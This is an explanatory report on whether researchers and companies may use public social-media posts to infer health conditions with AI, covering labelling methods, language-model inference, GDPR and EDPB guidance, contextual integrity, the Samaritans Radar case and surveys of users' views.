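# Using people's public social-media posts for AI health analysis: consent, privacy and the law, including for minors

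## How public posts are turned into statements about health

For more than a decade, researchers have collected public social-media posts and used software to estimate whether the people who wrote them are depressed, suicidal or autistic, or have another health condition. Much of this work uses posts from Reddit, X (formerly Twitter) and, for Chinese, Weibo. The usual aim is to find people in distress earlier than a clinic would. But the people posting were writing for other readers and for other reasons, so using their posts this way raises questions of consent, privacy and law, which get harder when the writer is a child.

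In this report, a *public post* is one that anyone can read without the author's approval, even if they need an account to do so. A *health inference* is a conclusion about a person's physical or mental health drawn from data that may not mention health.

Three hypothetical people all post publicly, but only the first discloses an illness. Ana, an adult, writes that a doctor has diagnosed her with depression. Ben, also an adult, never mentions his health, but a model infers depression from his posts about work, football and computer games. Chloe is 15 and posts under a pseudonym in an open forum for LGBTQ teenagers.

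To predict health from public posts, someone collects the posts, labels their authors, trains a model on the posts and labels (or gives instructions to an existing model), and gets an output about a post, a person or a population.

### Collecting posts and labelling their authors

Researchers collect posts through a platform's API (its official interface for programs), from archives that others have compiled, or by scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). An archive of Reddit covering just one month, April 2019, holds 18.3 million posts and 138.5 million comments.

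A recent Chinese dataset includes posts that people made outside the health forums where they were found. In *MATCHA*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Weibo communities devoted to seven conditions, including depression, autism and ADHD, and collected the public timelines of the people they found there, typically up to about a hundred recent posts each. The dataset covers about 46,000 users, a few of them counted more than once because they appear under several conditions. So a person who asked one question in an autism community may have contributed years of remarks about food and television as well.

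Nothing in the raw text says who is ill. Somebody has to decide, and there are four common ways of doing it.

One method is to look for a stated diagnosis. Jin and colleagues had a language model search for posts that mention a diagnosis, prescribed medication or treatment, or that directly say the writer has the condition. Ana's post is the kind this search is meant to find. When three researchers checked 200 posts by hand, they agreed with 88% of the model's positive labels. For ADHD and autism, the team also accepted statements by relatives, so an account can be labelled "autism" because a parent wrote about a child, even though the child posted nothing.

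Forum membership is easier to collect. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) combines self-identification with posts from forums such as r/depression and r/ADHD. It takes its healthy comparison group, the "controls", from forums on sport, travel and politics, and excludes anyone who posted in both kinds of forum. This can mislabel people, because someone can join a mental health forum without having the condition or have the condition without joining. Ben, who talks about football, could easily end up among the controls.

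These shortcuts can produce labels that look clinical. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of how trustworthy language models are in mental health, includes a task in which the model reads sixteen posts by one user and must choose the disorder that fits best. The five options include "SuicideWatch" and "offmychest", which are names of Reddit forums, not disorders.

The third option is to use human annotators, who may be clinicians who grade posts by severity, or trained readers. Jin and colleagues recruited 21 people with backgrounds in fields such as psychology, medicine and linguistics to mark symptoms and life events in 13,723 posts. Annotators notice things a keyword search misses, but they are still judging people they don't know from what those people write.

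The fourth method is to ask users directly about their health. eRisk, a yearly contest in which research teams test their systems on the same data, has used Beck's Depression Inventory, a questionnaire of 21 items each scored from 0 to 3. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021) reports that social-media users filled in the questionnaire and the organisers extracted their posting histories straight afterwards. This is the only one of the four methods in which the people who wrote the posts take an active part. It is slow, and the 2021 test set had just 80 people.

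### What language models changed

In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI* explains for lay readers the older way of building such a system, which has two phases. In training, developers give the system examples that people have already labelled "depressed" or "not depressed", and it finds statistical patterns that separate the two. In testing, they give it new examples and count how often its answers match the known labels. Such a system usually covers one or a few illnesses on one platform, and the labelled dataset is the expensive part of building it.

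A large language model has already learned from a very large amount of general text and can follow a written instruction, called a prompt. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 studies and traces the move from classifiers trained for a specific task towards prompting language models, which now also do some of the labelling.

*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (Gulino and Petrucci, 2026) shows how little a prompt requires. The basic prompt contains the post, a list of eight emotions such as hopelessness and worthlessness, and a request to mark each one true or false, with no examples. On a standard test set, the best model prompted this way scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how many of the positive labels are right) with recall (how many of the true cases the system finds). The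 best purpose-trained model scored 0.80. The researchers used a model that is free to download and ran it on their own hardware. Anybody who can scrape a forum can now do roughly the same without a dataset of patients or a clinic's cooperation.

The other change matters more for Ben. Language models can combine faint hints across many posts, none of which is about health. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, built a system called UMer that fills in Beck's questionnaire on a person's behalf. It works in three stages:

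1. A general language model reads the person's posting history in chunks and writes a running summary of their habits, moods and way of expressing themselves.
2. For each of the 21 items, the system retrieves the 25 posts that seem most relevant.
3. The model sorts those posts into direct evidence, which describes the symptom, and indirect evidence, which never mentions it but may imply it. It then picks the score that the person would probably have chosen.

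In one worked example, a user had joked online and also described sitting alone all day. A rival method treated the jokes as a sign that the person could still enjoy things, and scored "loss of pleasure" at 1. UMer's summary included the person's tendency to joke when embarrassed or stressed, so the system discounted the jokes and scored 2, matching the person's own answer. The researchers picked this example, so it should not carry too much weight, but it does show what kind of reasoning is now possible from posts that look cheerful.

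Other results support this. Jin and colleagues tested whether a model could tell which group a user came from without seeing anything posted in the condition's own community. The model achieved an F1 score of 0.84 on ordinary timeline posts alone, compared with 0.95 on the community posts. Fewer than 5% of the timeline posts contained an explicit clinical cue, and hiding those cues barely lowered the score. However, the model predicted membership of a group that the researchers had assembled, and nobody had examined the people in it. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation and links each guess to the posts behind it, was right in 86.7% of cases on one benchmark. A collector who does not know that Chloe is 15 might be able to estimate her age.

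A model may be able to detect signs of a person's suicide risk without using that person's own posts. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) compared 500 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts, with 500 who had never posted in any mental-health forum. They kept only what the first group had written before first posting in r/SuicideWatch. Two psychologists read the earlier posts of 150 of these users and found nothing explicitly suicidal in 87% of the histories. A relatively small language model, trained for the task, separated the two groups with an accuracy of 0.84 using the users' own posts. Accuracy was 0.83 using only posts by their closest contacts, and 0.90 using both.

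These inferences are still not reliable. The best versions of UMer put 40% of people in the correct severity band (minimal, mild, moderate or severe) on one test set and 52% on another. A dummy system that answered "1" to every question got 34% right in the 2021 contest that supplied the second set. The comparison is rough, since the two papers draw the bands at slightly different scores, but it suggests that a system could match much of UMer's accuracy without analysing any posts. Errors also affect some groups more than others. In-Mind cites studies in which women were more likely than men to be falsely labelled as having an eating disorder, and in which a system detected depression less accurately in Black Americans than in White Americans. Ben may not be depressed, but the system will still have produced a statement about his health. Whether the law treats such a guess as health data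 is a separate question.

### Trends, training and individuals

The same machinery serves three purposes, and they do not raise the same worries.

**Counting trends in a population.** Gulino and Petrucci applied their prompt to 469,692 posts from four Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and May 2025. They turned the emotions into a severity score, weighting suicidal intent most heavily, and plotted monthly averages for each forum. The average post in r/depression scored about 7, the start of their "severe" band, while the median in r/anxiety was about 2. Scores rose slightly in early 2025. These charts don't name anyone and might be useful to a health agency. But the model had to score every post separately to produce the data for them, and the researchers decide whether to keep those scores and whether to leave them linked to usernames.

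**Training a model.** Posts can be used to build a dataset or a model that other people can later use for purposes the collector did not foresee. Ana's frank post is more useful for this than Ben's silence because it already contains a label. The resulting dataset or model can also closely reflect a single person. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve chatbot characters, each built from a different user's posting history. Teams in the 2025 contest interviewed the characters to work out how depressed each one was. CLEF eRisk's *Call for Participation* for 2026, the tenth edition, again lists a task on detecting depression in conversation.

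**Judging one individual.** In another part of the 2025 contest, systems read each person's discussions in order and could raise an alert for depression at any point, but could not withdraw it. The test set had 102 users labelled as depressed and 807 controls. The best entry flagged 94% of the users labelled as depressed, 77% of its alerts were correct, and it typically needed only eight of a person's writings. Eight of the 50 entries flagged nearly everyone.

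Figures like these make the systems look more reliable than they would be on a real platform, because researchers use test sets with a much higher proportion of cases. In the suicide study, half the users were cases. At its best, the model caught about 90% of them and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If one in a hundred users on a real platform would go on to post in such a forum, the model would raise about 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones among 10,000 users. False alerts hardly affect a monthly average if the errors are steady, but they matter a great deal to a person who receives a worried message or whose insurer or employer obtains the score.

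Analysts can switch from one purpose to another without new technology. For example, a team that has scored every post in a forum to plot a trend can sort the same table by username to see each user's scores.

### The legal and ethical vocabulary

Much of the legal debate uses terms from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law. *Personal data* means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A pseudonym does not exclude information from this definition, so Chloe's posts can be personal data even though her name appears nowhere. The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. A university that scrapes a forum for its own study is normally a controller, separate from the platform.

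Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of *special-category data*, which include information about health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Ana's diagnosis clearly qualifies. Chloe's presence in her forum suggests her sexual orientation, and whether Ben's data qualify depends on how the law treats inferences.

Research has a second set of rules, older than most data-protection law. An *ethics board*, which Americans call an institutional review board, is a committee that reviews research on people, usually before it begins. It weighs the risks to participants against the study's value and considers whether the researchers must ask for consent. A company that analyses posts for a product may never submit its work to one.

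The platform's terms are a contract that sets out what users agree to when they sign up, and what outsiders may collect and through which channel. A platform can enforce its terms by cutting off access or going to court.

Different bodies write and enforce platform terms, research ethics rules and data protection law, and permission under one does not carry over to the others. Suppose a European university wants to study Chloe's forum. The platform grants access through its API, and the ethics board decides that a study of public posts needs no full review. The university still needs a basis in the GDPR for using data about teenagers' sexual orientation, which neither the platform nor the board can supply. Another study might satisfy the GDPR but breach the platform's terms, or satisfy both and still be rejected by an ethics board that thinks the risk of exposing a 15-year-old is too high.

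## Does posting publicly count as consent?

Researchers and companies that collect posts without asking often say that the posts were public anyway. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. The author chose to publish the post.
2. Whoever publishes a post accepts that other people will read it.
3. Analysing a post is only a form of reading it.
4. So analysing the post needs no further permission.

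Many people who do this kind of analysis believe that posting publicly counts as consent in some sense. *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (Norval and Henderson, 2019) cites a survey in which many researchers considered posts acceptable to use if anyone could see them without signing in. This view also fits ordinary life. If a colleague reads Ana's posts for a few months and concludes that her depression is getting worse, the colleague did not need her permission. A program that reaches the same conclusion seems to differ only in speed.

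### Testing the premises

Ana chose to publish, but not everyone whose data end up in a study has done so. Zimmer's *But the data is already public* (2010) describes the best-known example. In 2008, sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of a whole year of students at a college they did not name. Within days, Zimmer worked out from the published codebook that it was Harvard. Facebook, the college and an ethics board had all given permission, but nobody had asked the students. The team had employed Harvard research assistants to download the profiles. Facebook let users restrict a profile to people at their own university, so the assistants could probably see profiles that students had shared with Harvard but not with the public.

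People also appear in posts they did not write. When a parent writes on Weibo about a child's autism, only the parent has chosen to publish.

It is hard to deny that people who post publicly accept having readers. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya point out in *Privacy in Public?* that social-media data are public, people know it, and that is part of their appeal. But expecting something is different from agreeing to it. Someone who eats lunch by a café window expects passers-by to look in, but she has not agreed to let one of them stand there every day and write down what she eats.

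Most of the disagreement is about whether analysing public posts is any different from reading them. Jason Kaufman, who led the Facebook study, asked whether a researcher taking notes in a public square would need the consent of everyone there. Zimmer rejected the comparison because an observer in a square sees whoever happens to pass, cannot watch everybody at once, and learns little beyond what people look like. Kaufman's team sought out every student in the year by name and returned each year. They recorded home states, political views, sexual interests and friendships, and combined these with university housing records. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum similarly distinguishes between ten people seeing into your shopping trolley on ten different days and one party recording and storing what is in it.

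Analysis can also produce information that was not in the post. Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?*, distinguishes the data people share from the information others extract from it. Someone who writes that a friend's behaviour was disappointing means to tell readers about the friend, not to supply evidence of paranoia. Human readers also draw conclusions the writer never intended, which is a problem for this distinction. Orrù admits that it is unclear which technical procedures would count as extraction.

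Heike Felzmann and Rónán Kennedy suggest a more practical distinction in SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016). A person who regularly complains about work and the weather can hardly object if readers notice their mood, but it is much harder to claim that they deliberately revealed what a program finds in the timing of their posts or their choice of photo filters. By this test, a program that picks out Ana's own statement is doing something close to reading, unlike one that infers Ben's depression from remarks about football.

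Even if all analysis were a form of reading, posting publicly would not by itself be consent to AI health analysis. People who let anyone read their posts have not agreed to every kind of reading for every purpose, just as a museum that admits everyone has not agreed to let visitors make casts of the statues.

Zimmer's argument has limits too. Much of what made the Harvard case look bad, such as the closed profiles and housing records, is absent when someone scrapes an open forum. He also argues that moving people's information from its intended setting into a database affronts their dignity, even if no harm follows. Taken literally, that would condemn a historian who compiles a century of letters to newspapers, and an appeal to dignity alone is not enough to distinguish the historian from the Harvard team. Zimmer is more convincing on the narrower point that people can reasonably object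 to a use of their information before it harms anyone. Kaufman had asked what hackers could want with the data, as if damage were the only possible complaint.

### What valid consent requires

Norval and Henderson quote the American Psychological Association's definition of informed consent as a process in which researchers explain their project and people agree to take part because they understand its methods and goals. Consent is usually valid only if the person knows what they are agreeing to (informed), agrees to a particular use (specific), is free to refuse (voluntary) and can change their mind (revocable). The GDPR has similar requirements, and consent for the use of health data must also be explicit.

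A public post meets these conditions poorly. Ana posted voluntarily, but she cannot have agreed to a study she knew nothing about, which researchers may have designed years later. She can delete her post but not the copies others have made. Chloe is 15, so she might not be able to give valid consent even if researchers asked her.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities and issues guidance on the GDPR, takes the same view. In July 2026 it adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. The board writes in paragraph 45 that people who make their personal data available online, even on a page open to everyone, have not thereby consented to scraping for a specific purpose. The absence of a robots.txt file, where site owners list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone,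 does not count as consent either. The board also warns that consent is hard to revoke in practice, because developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model once they have trained it.

These guidelines cover private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI. They do not directly address a university that runs a classifier on Reddit posts, and the board may revise them after the consultation. But the GDPR has only one definition of consent, so if posting does not count as consent for the company, it probably does not for the university either.

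Norval and Henderson describe a dispute over how specific consent has to be. Supporters of *broad consent* favor a single agreement at the outset that covers many uses, while supporters of *dynamic consent* want people to be able to grant and withdraw permission for particular data and studies. Dynamic consent gives people more control, but repeated requests tire them and some drop out. The dispute does little to support the argument that posting publicly counts as consent, because even broad consent involves asking people and getting an answer.

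Platforms require new users to accept their terms of service. This is the closest most posters have come to agreeing to anything, and it is a poor substitute for consent. Diamantis notes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that people neither read nor understand these terms, largely because companies make them difficult. Clearer drafting would have limited benefit because, as Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), people cannot understand every relevant fact at the moment they click. Someone who joined Reddit in 2012, for example, could not have known what a language model would later be able to infer from their posts.

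The terms are also vague. Felzmann and Kennedy examined Facebook's data policy for SCL and found broad purposes, such as personalising content and improving advertising, which they doubted were explicit enough to cover analysing a user's mental health. Acceptance is not very voluntary either, since a person who wants to post in a support forum must accept all the terms or stay out. Sometimes the terms even weaken a collector's claim to have consent. Facebook at that time banned automated collection without its permission and required anyone who gathered information from users to get their consent, so a researcher who scraped Facebook could hardly cite those terms as proof that users had agreed.

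Worries like these led Jaiswal and a co-author to delete a model they had built to screen for autism, along with the dataset they had trained it on. The dataset contained tweets with the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic, which autistic people use to identify themselves. In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain the decision and call for explicit consent from both the people whose posts train a model and the community it is supposed to serve. They add that ethics board approval does not necessarily make a study ethical.

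### Other things that look like consent

People who say that posters have consented often have another justification in mind, such as the lack of a reasonable expectation of privacy. But a poster can expect others to use their data without consenting to it. The EDPB treats expectation and consent separately. It considers people's expectations when weighing a company's interests against theirs, which is only necessary when the company isn't relying on consent. It accepts that people who make data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it, particularly if the platform warns users about scraping. They cannot reasonably expect scraping if the platform forbids and blocks it. The board also says that people cannot be assumed to expect every purpose and every user.

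Consenting to one act leaves a person free to refuse the next, whereas waiving a right means that nobody has to ask them again. Ana told everyone about her depression, so she has plausibly waived any right to complain that her readers know, but not necessarily her other rights. Orrù discusses Thomas Ploug's proposal for a right not to be profiled by AI on the basis of publicly available data, because profiling can lead to stigma and social control. If Ana has this right, she does not lose it by publishing her diagnosis. She would have to agree to the profiling itself. Orrù doubts that this could work in practice, because people cannot check who is profiling them, perhaps years later.

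Using someone's information without consent can also be right. Paramedics treat unconscious patients, and Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may sometimes share information with public-health officials against a patient's wishes. In these cases, whoever uses the information has to show that the benefit justifies the use and that no less intrusive option would work. Felzmann and Kennedy point out in the SCL article that wanting to help someone is not the same as being obliged to act. A researcher who thinks that posters have already consented has no reason to justify the use in this way.

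### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the most influential attempt to explain why some uses of public information are wrong. Nissenbaum introduced it to legal scholars in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and applied it there to surveillance in public. Under this theory, a use of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared it, whether or not the information was secret.

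In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is sent. She calls this condition the *transmission principle*. Examples are "in confidence", "required by law" and "with the subject's consent", so consent is only one of many possible conditions.

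Suppose Ana posts about her diagnosis in a depression forum. She is both subject and sender, the recipients are mostly people with the same illness, and the condition for sharing is something like mutual support. When a laboratory scrapes the forum, it becomes a new recipient and doesn't meet that condition, because it gives nothing back and Ana does not know it is there. On the face of it, this is a breach, but a full assessment also considers who gains and loses, how values such as autonomy and free speech are affected, and whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines the purpose of medicine. Forum members who think outsiders are scoring them might similarly stop writing frankly.

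The theory is especially useful for inferences. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they hold purchase records legitimately, they may also hold whatever they can deduce from them. Nissenbaum disagrees. She thinks information about pregnancy has its own, stricter norms, and that if either set of norms is extended, the stricter ones should extend to purchases of the vitamins and toiletries that reveal a pregnancy.

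Critics complain that Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is conservative because it starts by favouring existing norms. She answers that this is only a presumption, which a better practice can overturn. She concedes that some norms may survive because they suit powerful people.

A more serious problem is that two careful people can apply the theory and get different answers. Diamantis explains that new technologies often have no settled norms, so the analyst has to pick an older setting that resembles the new one. Scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, for instance. One person might compare an open depression forum to a support group, where taking notes for outsiders would be a betrayal, while another might compare it to a newspaper's letters page, where taking notes would be unremarkable. Diamantis predicts that if judges adopted the theory, companies would usually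 win, because they can afford to argue for the convenient comparison in case after case. An ethics board with no company in front of it might do better, but it would still have to choose a comparison.

The five parameters also leave out what the recipient does with the information. A team could move from plotting trends to rating individuals without changing any of the five. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

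### The case for not asking

Even if posting publicly doesn't count as consent, there is a respectable argument for collecting posts without asking. We may usually observe what others do in public. Historians, journalists and novelists rely on this, and requiring permission for every observation would be too restrictive. Collecting posts could also have large benefits. The SCL article cites an estimate that close to 30% of people in the United States will have major depression at some point in their lives, and many of them might do better if somebody noticed earlier.

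Asking for consent is also often impractical. Nobody could contact the writers of several hundred thousand Reddit posts, some of whom will have abandoned their accounts. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely be available for large-scale scraping, for roughly this reason. Reaching people is hard even in small studies. Norval and Henderson sought volunteers by writing to the administrators of 50 British medical support groups on Facebook, but they got little help and some hostile replies, and had to turn to advertisements and posters.

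Asking for consent can also skew the results. If the most distressed people ignore the request, a chart of depression over time will show less depression than the population really has.

The strength of these points depends on the purpose. They are strongest for counting trends, where the sample has to be large and representative and no single person matters to the result. They are weaker for building a dataset, since researchers can pay or persuade people to donate their posts, even if they get fewer that way. They are weakest for judging an individual, because a system that can single out an account can usually message its owner first. Whatever the purpose, researchers who find consent too difficult to get still don't have it and need another justification.

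### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, put the publication argument into practice on 29 October 2014, when it launched a free Twitter plug-in called Radar. Subscribers received an email when someone they followed tweeted a worrying phrase. The phrases included "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. The email linked to the tweet and to advice on how to offer support. Radar scanned only public tweets, which subscribers could have read without it.

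Nobody told people that Radar was scanning their tweets. They could opt out by sending the charity a direct message, as ITPro reported in *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*, but only if they knew the app existed. A petition against it passed 1,200 signatures, according to The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll*. The petition's supporters feared that stalkers and bullies would learn when their targets were at their lowest. Others worried that people would censor their tweets and that Twitter would become a less safe place to look for support. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, closed it for good in March 2015 and deleted the data.

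Samaritans defended Radar by saying that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, disagreed in a December 2014 letter, which the specialist blog Information Rights and Wrongs obtained and published in full (*ICO*, 2015). The ICO concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act then in force. It wrote that people would not reasonably expect their words to trigger an automatic alert, and that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet. It also noted press reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, but it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage.

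Radar should have been an easy case for the publication argument, because the tweets were public and the alert went to someone who already followed the author. But the email added a judgement that the author might be in trouble, and if the press figure was right, that judgement was wrong 24 times out of 25. Without the email, a follower reading the same tweet would have seen a joke or a bad day.

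Contextual integrity better explains what people disliked. Radar sent information to the same followers as before, but it changed the kind of information, from a passing remark to a sign of suicide risk, and the condition under which they received it, from a chance sighting to an automatic alert. The third part of Nissenbaum's test also weighs against Radar, because people in distress were using Twitter to support one another and some expected to write less openly if Radar stayed. On Zimmer's view, the lack of proven harm would not excuse Radar.

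The aim of saving lives did not justify running Radar without consent, though in principle it could have. Few of the alerts were right, and the charity had an obvious alternative, which was to let people nominate friends to receive alerts about them. That version would have covered fewer people, but all of them would have known about it.

### Ana and Ben

Under the publication argument, a researcher could analyse both Ana's and Ben's posts without asking them. The argument is much stronger for Ana because she stated her diagnosis publicly, so a program that finds the statement extracts only information she had already made public.

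Someone who insists on valid consent would say the researcher should ask Ana, because she agreed to have readers, not to join a dataset. Zimmer would agree, and would think the collection wronged her even if she never heard about it. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on where she wrote. There is a presumption against the researcher if she posted in a support forum, but a much weaker one if she was telling her story as part of a public campaign about depression. A researcher who relies on benefits instead of consent could make a fair case for counting Ana in a monthly average, but would need a far stronger one to send someone else an alert about her.

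Ben never published anything about his health, so in his case the publication argument depends entirely on the claim that analysis is only reading. He cannot have consented to reveal a depression that he may not know about or may not have, and he has not waived any right to keep his health private. Under contextual integrity, the norms for health information apply to the conclusion drawn from his remarks, even if the remarks themselves are harmless. Ben might still benefit if a model detected something that he and his friends had missed. But anyone who wants to act on that possibility has to justify it by the likely benefit to people like him, after allowing for how often the model is wrong.

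## What users say and do when they are asked

Much of the argument over consent depends on what people expect to happen to their public posts. Some researchers have asked social-media users hypothetical questions, and others have asked people to hand over their posts and counted how many agreed.

### Surveys of Twitter users

In July 2016, researchers surveyed 268 people with public Twitter accounts, nearly all in the United States, through a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these users, 61% did not know that researchers could use their tweets, which is why *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research* (Reynolds, 2020) mentions the survey. Only 21% felt uncomfortable about the idea of researchers using tweets, but 65% said no when asked if researchers "should be able to use tweets in research without user permission".

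The survey's introduction may have influenced these answers. It gave the stock market and communication within social groups as examples of research topics, both less sensitive than depression. It also said that researchers usually do not tell the people whose tweets they use, which may have encouraged respondents to object.

The researchers then asked people how they would feel about a study using one of their own tweets under various conditions:

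| Condition | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| A program analyses the tweet and no researcher reads it | 17% |
| The study covers millions of tweets | 21% |
| Researchers read the tweet | 37% |
| The study covers only a few dozen tweets | 47% |
| Researchers tell the user afterwards | 50% |
| The user had deleted the tweet | 64% |
| Researchers never tell the user | 67% |

AI health analysis usually meets two of the conditions that bothered people least, because a program reads the posts and the dataset is large. But users usually aren't told, which was one of the conditions that bothered people most. Systems that score a person for depression also need much more than one tweet, and 49% of respondents were uncomfortable with the use of someone's entire Twitter history.

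*Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research* (Williams, Burnap and Sloan, 2017) reports a survey of 564 British Twitter users recruited through social networks, of whom about 365 answered the relevant questions. About half were quite or very concerned about government departments (49%) and companies (51%) using their tweets, but only 16% about universities using them for research. Still, 80% said they would expect researchers to ask for consent before publishing their posts in academic work. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had about twice the odds of greater concern about government and commercial use as heterosexual respondents, which is relevant to a forum like Chloe's, though the survey was for adults only.

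People also care whether researchers are looking for particular individuals. *Public Concern About Monitoring Twitter Users and Their Conversations* (2017) surveyed 603 American adults about monitoring Twitter to find patients for clinical trials. Nearly half agreed that this was a form of eavesdropping that invaded their privacy, while over a third disagreed. Golder, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media*, reviewed 17 studies and found that people's attitudes to researchers depended on the expected benefits, who the researchers were and whether their methods were valid.

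### Asking about depression

For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) held five focus groups in the western United States with 26 Twitter users, 16 of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. Many participants said that anyone who keeps a public account has accepted that others will analyse it. Most were comfortable with researchers estimating how common depression is in a population, as long as the results were anonymous and combined. One woman compared it to fluoride in drinking water, which people get whether or not they choose it but which does more good than harm.

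Participants were much less comfortable with picking out individuals. One man with a history of depression said even his relatives responded to a bad mood by asking if he had taken his medication. A woman thought a message saying she seemed low might make her feel worse. But they liked the idea of a psychiatrist using the same technology to follow a patient's mood between appointments, if the patient agreed.

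Some of this acceptance was based on mistaken beliefs. Participants thought they were safe because they had deleted old tweets, because Twitter would not let anyone scroll back far enough, or because they had few followers. None of these would necessarily stop a researcher from using tweets already collected through Twitter's API.

For *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (2019), Ford, Curlewis and colleagues surveyed 183 British social-media users aged 16 and over in 2018. They recruited many of them through mental-health charities, so 62% had had depressive symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. The researchers described software that could work out from an individual's Facebook content whether they were depressed, in order to tell them about services, and asked respondents to assume that it worked well. Of the respondents, 60% supported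 the idea in general, 44% would consent to an analysis of their own content, and 15% would be comfortable with it happening without their explicit consent.

The same people answered very differently depending on whether they would be asked first. Of the 69 who would have consented, at least 45 were not comfortable with the analysis going ahead without their consent. They were also less comfortable with a human doing the analysis than with an algorithm, and with advertising by businesses than with offers from mental-health charities, though on average they leaned against all of these.

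These figures may overstate objections to the use of public posts. Three quarters of the respondents said that when they described their state of mind on Facebook, they did so for friends only. The survey was also open when news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The figures could also understate objections, because the question assumed an accurate system with a helpful purpose, and real systems may be neither accurate nor helpful.

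Ben would probably find such a question hard to answer. Only 23% of respondents thought a recent low mood would show in their public online activity, and most of those asked said they posted less when they were low. People who think their posts reveal nothing have little reason to worry about having them searched.

### Opinion since 2025

More recent surveys have mostly asked about training AI on people's data, and the answers are strongly negative. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers in 2025, mostly in Europe. They asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among the researchers and developers.

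The sample came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the 90% is not a reliable estimate for any country. Loakman and Lin also discuss the question mainly in terms of copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking of novelists rather than patients. The more useful finding is that people who build these systems approve of taking public data far more often than the people who supply it, which makes the builders' own sense of what users will accept a poor guide.

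A survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany had a stronger sample but a less neutral sponsor. The privacy campaign group noyb, which has threatened Meta with legal action, commissioned it from the Gallup Institute and published the results in *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, and 27% had never heard of the plan. The 7% figure doesn't mean that everyone else objected, because some may have been indifferent. noyb asked about awareness because users' reasonable expectations matter in European law when a company trains on their data without consent.

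*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects unsolicited social-media comments about harm from AI, including complaints that companies quietly change their terms to allow training on users' data and make it difficult to opt out. Because it selects comments that describe harm, it cannot show how many users share these complaints.

People seem more relaxed when they can see what a model has concluded about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. On average, participants were more curious than distressed, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They objected to inferences that misrepresented them and to some accurate ones that they thought the system didn't need. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside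 apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's own company doing so. But they had chosen to use ChatGPT and to take part in the study, whereas Ben has not chosen any involvement with the laboratory that scrapes his posts.

None of these recent studies included questions about inferring illness from public posts. The older survey by Ford and colleagues is more directly relevant to that topic.

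### Why people who aren't worried still object

Low concern and strong objection often appear in the same data. In the 2016 American survey, at least 44% of respondents must have thought researchers should not use tweets without permission, even though such use didn't make them uncomfortable.

These views are consistent, because people can expect no harm from the use of their posts and still want to decide whether it happens. Most of those who objected were not planning to refuse. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said they would agree if a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 14% said they would not, and the rest said it would depend.

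Reynolds interviewed Martin (not his real name), who had used Twitter to talk about his mental health when he was terrified of losing his job. He was telling nobody else some of what he posted. He supports research and often fills in surveys on mental health, but he wants to choose when he takes part. Reynolds also interviewed Sarah-Louise Kelly, who blogged for years about depression and trauma. Kelly resents the thought that researchers may have used her writing without contacting her, and asks what she and her community would gain from it.

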